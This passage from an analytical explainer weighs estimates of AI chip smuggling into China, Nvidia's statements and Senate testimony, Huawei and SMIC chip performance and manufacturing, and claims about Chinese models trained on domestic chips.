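Estimates for later years are much larger. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covers 2024. Epoch AI covered 2024 and 2025, and compared its estimate with one from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Because smugglers had moved to newer chips, Epoch AI counted in H100-equivalents, which measure the combined arithmetic speed of different chips. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 counts as more than two H100s.

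| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Chips | Not given | Hundreds to low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimates roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, and all of them draw on much of the same journalism.

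Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one of which was to multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. Interviews like SCMP's can help count sellers, but the volume per seller affects the total more and is harder to learn.

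Epoch AI's other method started with about 282,000 H100-equivalents of chips that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted or had gone missing. It reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that 25% of cases come to light, with a range of 10% to 80%.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000. In March 2026 the US government charged three people over servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors valued the servers in the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion but explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China. They have yet to prove the charges in court.

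The second case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allowed that none might have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

A guilty plea in the case of a company called Hao Global is firmer evidence, though the numbers are smaller. The plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In another prosecution, the Justice Department alleges that in about May 2023, a month before SCMP's story, three people began conspiring to send servers to China. If prosecutors prove this, it will show that some people were already planning larger shipments than the Shenzhen vendors were offering.

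Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't rely on interviews with sellers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it could also have innocent causes, since countries often differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and concluded its own tally almost certainly understated the diversion.

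### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Nvidia long maintained that smugglers were not getting its most advanced chips into China. When a news site reported one alleged scheme in December 2025, the company said it had seen no evidence and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to an AFP article in The Straits Times. Nvidia had good reason to play the problem down, because proof of large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales.

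On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of such smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). But he insisted that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

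Huang's admission is credible because it went against Nvidia's interest. It confirms that smuggling happens, as SCMP reported in 2023, but Huang gave no figure that would help to choose between the estimates. The admission also does not show that the vendor in Huaqiangbei had an A100 to sell.

Huang also testified that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, after getting the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia therefore had serious doubts about a major customer six months before it used the words "far-fetched" in denying a different allegation. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to an AP story in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that chips often sat in their boxes for weeks or months before data centres installed them, which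 could explain part of the gap Bloomberg found.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. CSIS noted in 2023 that the Chinese company iFlytek had used A100s this way. Epoch AI excluded rented chips from its smuggling estimate because US rules generally allowed such rentals. Evidence that a Chinese developer used banned chips therefore does not prove that the chips were in China.

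At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott grouped smuggling and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Most of that remote renting was lawful at the time, unless a particular sale or use broke another rule.

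SCMP's January 2026 article on the H200 mentioned that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to limit such renting. The law had not changed by early November, when the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Later that month, the new BIS rule on remote access made his description outdated.

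## Checking reports on Huawei, SMIC and the training of Chinese models

A headline about Chinese progress in AI chips can rest on any of four claims:

- Huawei or another company has designed a chip that performs well.
- A Chinese factory can make the chip, using a particular process.
- The factory can make it in large numbers.
- A developer has trained a model on it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, Huawei can design a fast chip and have it made in Taiwan, and a factory that makes a good phone processor may not be able to make a million AI chips.

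### How well the chips perform

In September 2024 SCMP's Che Pan reported in *Huawei's AI chips take another step forward* that Huawei had sent samples of its Ascend 910C AI chip to large Chinese server companies for testing. Pan's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei guns for Nvidia market share in China*. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that ByteDance, Baidu and China Mobile were in early talks to buy the chip, as TrendForce noted. Together, the two reports make it likely that Huawei had working chips and was looking for customers, but they are not evidence of the chip's speed or of Huawei's ability to deliver it in quantity.

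Huawei published little about its Ascend AI chips. Chen wrote in SCMP's *Trump's new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei's secretive Ascend AI chips* (May 2025) that the only public information came from outside teardowns, in which a laboratory takes a product apart to learn how its chips were made. Chen still described the chips as rivalling Nvidia's in performance, but gave no measurement. A teardown can reveal a chip's size, layout and manufacturing process, but measuring its speed requires running software on it.

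SCMP had a performance figure for the 910C by the time Washington agreed to H200 sales. In *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei*, Cao cited TPP scores of 15,832 for the H200 and 12,800 for the 910C from a Bernstein Research report. Both are sound. The H200's score matches its specifications, and the 910C's corresponds to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, close to the 780 trillion per chip that Huawei's figure for the CloudMatrix 384 implies. Cao described TPP as the number of calculations a chip completes per second, omitting that this number is multiplied by the bit length.

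By these scores, the 910C has 81% of the arithmetic speed of an H100 or H200, which have the same TPP. But in earlier tests by DeepSeek, it reached about 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

The gap is wider in training. In July 2026 somebody leaked a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that about four Huawei chips equalled one of Nvidia's. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested that ratio against Nvidia's GB300 and found that it depended on the work:

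| What is compared | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Rated arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training a leading model | 8 to 10 |

Huawei does worst at training because training depends more on arithmetic and on exchanges between chips, which one slow link or failed machine can hold up. The training and inference ratios are estimates from Cunningham's model, not measurements. They still show why readers should ask which task is being compared when a story calls a Chinese chip a rival to Nvidia's.

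TPP is also a rough way to compare different types of chip. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes the choice Chinese companies face between versatile GPUs and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which engineers design for a narrow set of tasks. An ASIC may run closer to its rated speed on the calculations it was designed for and do badly on others. The headline attributes the redesign to US export curbs. They are probably one cause, but Google has used its own ASICs for AI since 2015 without export controls forcing it to.

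Huawei has announced that the Ascend 960 will go on sale in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, and each generation is supposed to double the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press story, also lists an Ascend 980 for 2029.

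Two doublings would make the 970 four times as fast as the current 950. Cunningham estimates that the GB300 does arithmetic about five times as fast as the 950DT, the version of the 950 with more memory. So if Huawei keeps to its schedule, the 970 will arrive in 2028 a little slower than the GB300, which Nvidia began shipping in 2025. Huawei again plans to compensate by linking as many as 100,000 chips in a cluster.

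### Who made the chips

Chen's SCMP article credited Huawei with the "ability to produce advanced chips". Huawei designs its chips but relies on other companies, at that time mainly TSMC, to manufacture them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says Huawei reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making 2 million pieces of silicon for Ascend processors. Each Ascend 910C contains two, so that would be enough for a million chips. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 1.05 million is close, though both figures may come from the same reporting.

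The speed of a 910C is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. The Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor from late 2025, is a better test because SMIC made it in China.

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) explains the two main methods. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best of them shine it through a thin layer of water to sharpen the focus. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China.

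SMIC gets finer patterns from DUV machines by a method called self-aligned patterning:

1. The machine prints a row of widely spaced lines.
2. Engineers coat the sides of each line with a thin film.
3. They remove the original lines and leave the film standing. Each line has two sides, so there are now twice as many lines, half as far apart.
4. They can repeat the coating and removal to halve the spacing again.

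In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030 for SemiAnalysis and found signs of this method. The fins, the raised strips of silicon that form the transistors, are 32 nanometres apart, which suggests that SMIC printed lines 128 nanometres apart and divided the spacing by four.

The extra steps take time and money. Each can also misalign a layer or introduce a defect, so they tend to reduce the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a process needed 20 additional steps and each ruined 1% of the chips, the factory would lose 18% of its output.

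### What the Kirin 9030 teardowns found

Before anyone examined the Kirin 9030, different observers guessed that SMIC made it on a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved version of N+2, SMIC's second 7-nanometre-class process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, the next in the series. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reported that N+3 was significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes on sale elsewhere.

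Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, an older process in the same class. They measured a cheap phone chip made on N6.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre, millions | 113.4 | 107.7 |
| Distance between transistor gates, nanometres | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a standard cell, nanometres | 228 | 240 |
| Spacing of the lowest wiring layer, nanometres | 32.5 | About 40 |
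| Times the spacing of that wiring was halved | Two | One |

SMIC's N+3 process is 5% denser than TSMC's N6, though TSMC had EUV machines for N6 and SMIC had none. Its lowest wiring layer is also finer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop chips. Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison true but "cherry picked", because a chip's speed and power use depend on much more than one layer of wires. They found that SMIC had not overtaken Intel or TSMC, and that N+3 was more complex than N6 and could not match its cost.

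The finished processor performs like those in leading Android phones from three years earlier, and its efficiency is further behind. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it 5.4 times as efficient. SMIC is responsible for only part of that gap, because Huawei's core designs are also several years behind, and a phone benchmark can't show how much each contributes.

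SemiAnalysis sells teardowns and used the article to advertise its new laboratory and disparage TechInsights, its main competitor. It would have gained from catching TechInsights in a mistake, so their agreement on N+3 is good evidence. Neither company could learn SMIC's yield from a teardown, because faulty processors are never sold.

### How many chips China can make

Liang and Li (2026) write in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a DIGITIMES commentary, that SMIC's 7-nanometre-class capacity limits China's AI chips more than the skill of the country's chip designers does. The September 2026 Bloomberg story also reported that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Huawei had raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60% and blamed a shortage of components.

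Memory supply can also limit production. Bloomberg Economics expected Huawei to depend on stockpiles of foreign high-bandwidth memory, in a comment that IEEE ComSoc republished. Huawei has since put memory of its own design into the Ascend 950, but has disclosed little about how much of that memory can be produced.

Capacity may grow as other factories learn SMIC's methods. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong on government orders. Once Hua Hong is producing chips with these processes, a count of SMIC's wafers will understate the national total.

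Readers need to convert even a reliable count of Huawei chips before comparing it with Nvidia's sales. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. At three to five Ascends per GB300, they would do the inference work of 32,000 to 53,000 GB300s. DeepSeek intends to use them to run models, so the order is weak evidence about training. Huawei also still has to supply the chips.

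### A promise for 2029

In July 2026 SCMP reported on Yuanjiwei, a Shanghai start-up that had opened a pilot production line for two-dimensional semiconductors, materials only a few atoms thick. In the headline on the article page, the company "aims to build 5-nanometre equivalent chips without using EUV by 2029". The headline for sharing on social media is *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026).

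The milder headline describes a launch that has happened, and the stronger one an executive's forecast. SCMP attributed both to the company, which also claimed the line was the world's first of its kind. Jiang did not report what "equivalent" would mean. It could refer to density, speed or power use, and a chip can match a process on one of these but trail it on the others, as the Kirin 9030 shows.

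The pilot line uses 8-inch wafers, while factories make advanced silicon chips on 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The smaller size is normal for a pilot line, but the line is a long way from volume production. Reports of laboratory records need similar care. CSIS cites a Peking University team that announced a two-dimensional transistor 40% faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices. A processor needs billions of working transistors, and making one good transistor doesn't show that anyone knows how to make them in those numbers.

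SMIC may be able to reach the same target with conventional DUV machines alone. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further SMIC process using only these machines could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, though its chips would be harder and more expensive to make than those on N+3.

### What "trained on Chinese chips" means

SCMP's explanation of the stages of AI development is a good guide to its other stories. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) separates inference from two stages of training. In pre-training, the most demanding stage, a model learns patterns from a huge amount of data. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions. The headline described five models as "trained on local chips", but Shen warned that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

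News organisations differed on Huawei's role in training DeepSeek's V4 model, which was released in April 2026. SCMP's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* (Chow and Chen) reported that Huawei had adapted its Ascend systems to run V4, but that leading Chinese models still relied on US chips for training. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported Huawei as saying that V4's developers had used its chips for some of the training. Fortune (2026) gave Huawei's chips the largest role, reporting that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model.

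SCMP's account was the most cautious, and it has held up best. Cunningham points out that Huawei's statement did not specify the stage of training. Much of post-training consists of running the model to generate and score answers, and a company can truthfully describe doing this on Ascend chips as training, even if it did all the pre-training on Nvidia chips.

SCMP was less restrained in June, when Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The headline on the page has "major leap". Feng attributed the details to a social media post by the government of Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. The team also included research institutes and a university campus, but not DeepSeek, which had not commented.

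The claim is physically plausible. Updating every parameter in a model typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs about 25.6 terabytes. A thousand chips with 128 gigabytes each have 128 terabytes. But the government gave no running time, efficiency or test results, as Tom's Hardware noted. Without them, readers can't tell how well or for how long the team trained the model.

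DeepSeek had already tried pre-training on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since done better, pre-training its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training on 35 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham calculates that the cluster could have done this in about 33 days, which is consistent with Meituan's account.

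Meituan did not name the chip, but it disclosed that each one had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C and suggests something like Huawei's older 910B, which has 64. If so, TSMC may have made some of the silicon, and the model would be evidence that Chinese engineers can train on Chinese-designed chips, but not that SMIC can supply them.

LongCat-2.0 doesn't contradict Shen's warning, because it performs below the leading models. DeepSeek's V5 may be the next test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes that plan to STAR Market Daily, the Chinese outlet behind the "nuclear-level" story, which cited unnamed industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds the chip and a possible year. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference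 code* (Chu, 2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek released its software for running models on Ascend chips, and shares in companies linked to Huawei jumped. That software is for inference, not training, so its release doesn't confirm the V5 plan.

### What a training run costs

DeepSeek's paper on its earlier V3 model reports 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which many people took as the cost of building a leading model.

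Allen told Congress that the figure covered only the final, successful run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. The paper says much the same. Allen also said that the figure left out post-training, but the paper's total includes about 5,000 hours for it, or 0.2%. Cunningham estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing. If that was true of V3, computing for the whole project cost at least $28 million, not including salaries.

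The reported cost of DeepSeek's R1 is even lower. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* puts it at less than $300,000, but that covers only post-training on top of V3. Anyone starting from scratch would have to pay to train V3 first.

### Which Nvidia chips Chinese developers used

Developers sometimes disclose which chips they used. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) studied Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent says in its published notes it trained on H20s. They also asked how much they could have learned from the code alone. The code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a direct link between chips that Nvidia officially limits to data-centre models. That left a handful of candidates, including the A100, H100 and H20. The researchers could not tell from the code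 which of these Tencent had used, so the H20 claim depends on Tencent's own statement.

Gupta and colleagues treat Tencent's model as a sign that hardware controls are futile. The model does show that a company can train a strong model on chips below the US limits of 2023. But they say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, when its arithmetic speed is only about 15% of the H100's. Tencent would have needed between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of each H100, so the controls could still have raised its costs a great deal.

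The H800s used to train V3 could have reached DeepSeek lawfully before October 2023. The evidence about its later models is less clear. The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had supposedly set up data centres abroad, let inspectors see them, then taken them apart and shipped the chips to China. In December 2025, Nvidia called the scheme "far-fetched" and said that it had seen no evidence of such data centres but would pursue any tip. An unnamed US official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

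Neither report includes a document that outsiders can check, and the official may have relied on the same sources as The Information. Bloomberg's report that DeepSeek still trains largely on Nvidia chips is consistent with smuggling, but also with H800s bought in 2023 or chips rented abroad.

### Distillation

A developer short of chips can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The six included DeepSeek and SCMP's owner, Alibaba, so readers have reason to look for the ownership disclosure in the paper's stories on the subject.

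In talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. The dispute is partly about how much distillation matters. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

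If the accusation is true, a strong Chinese model is weaker evidence about Chinese chips than it seems, because some of its ability came from computing that an American company paid for. The cost of the final training run would also leave out that computing.
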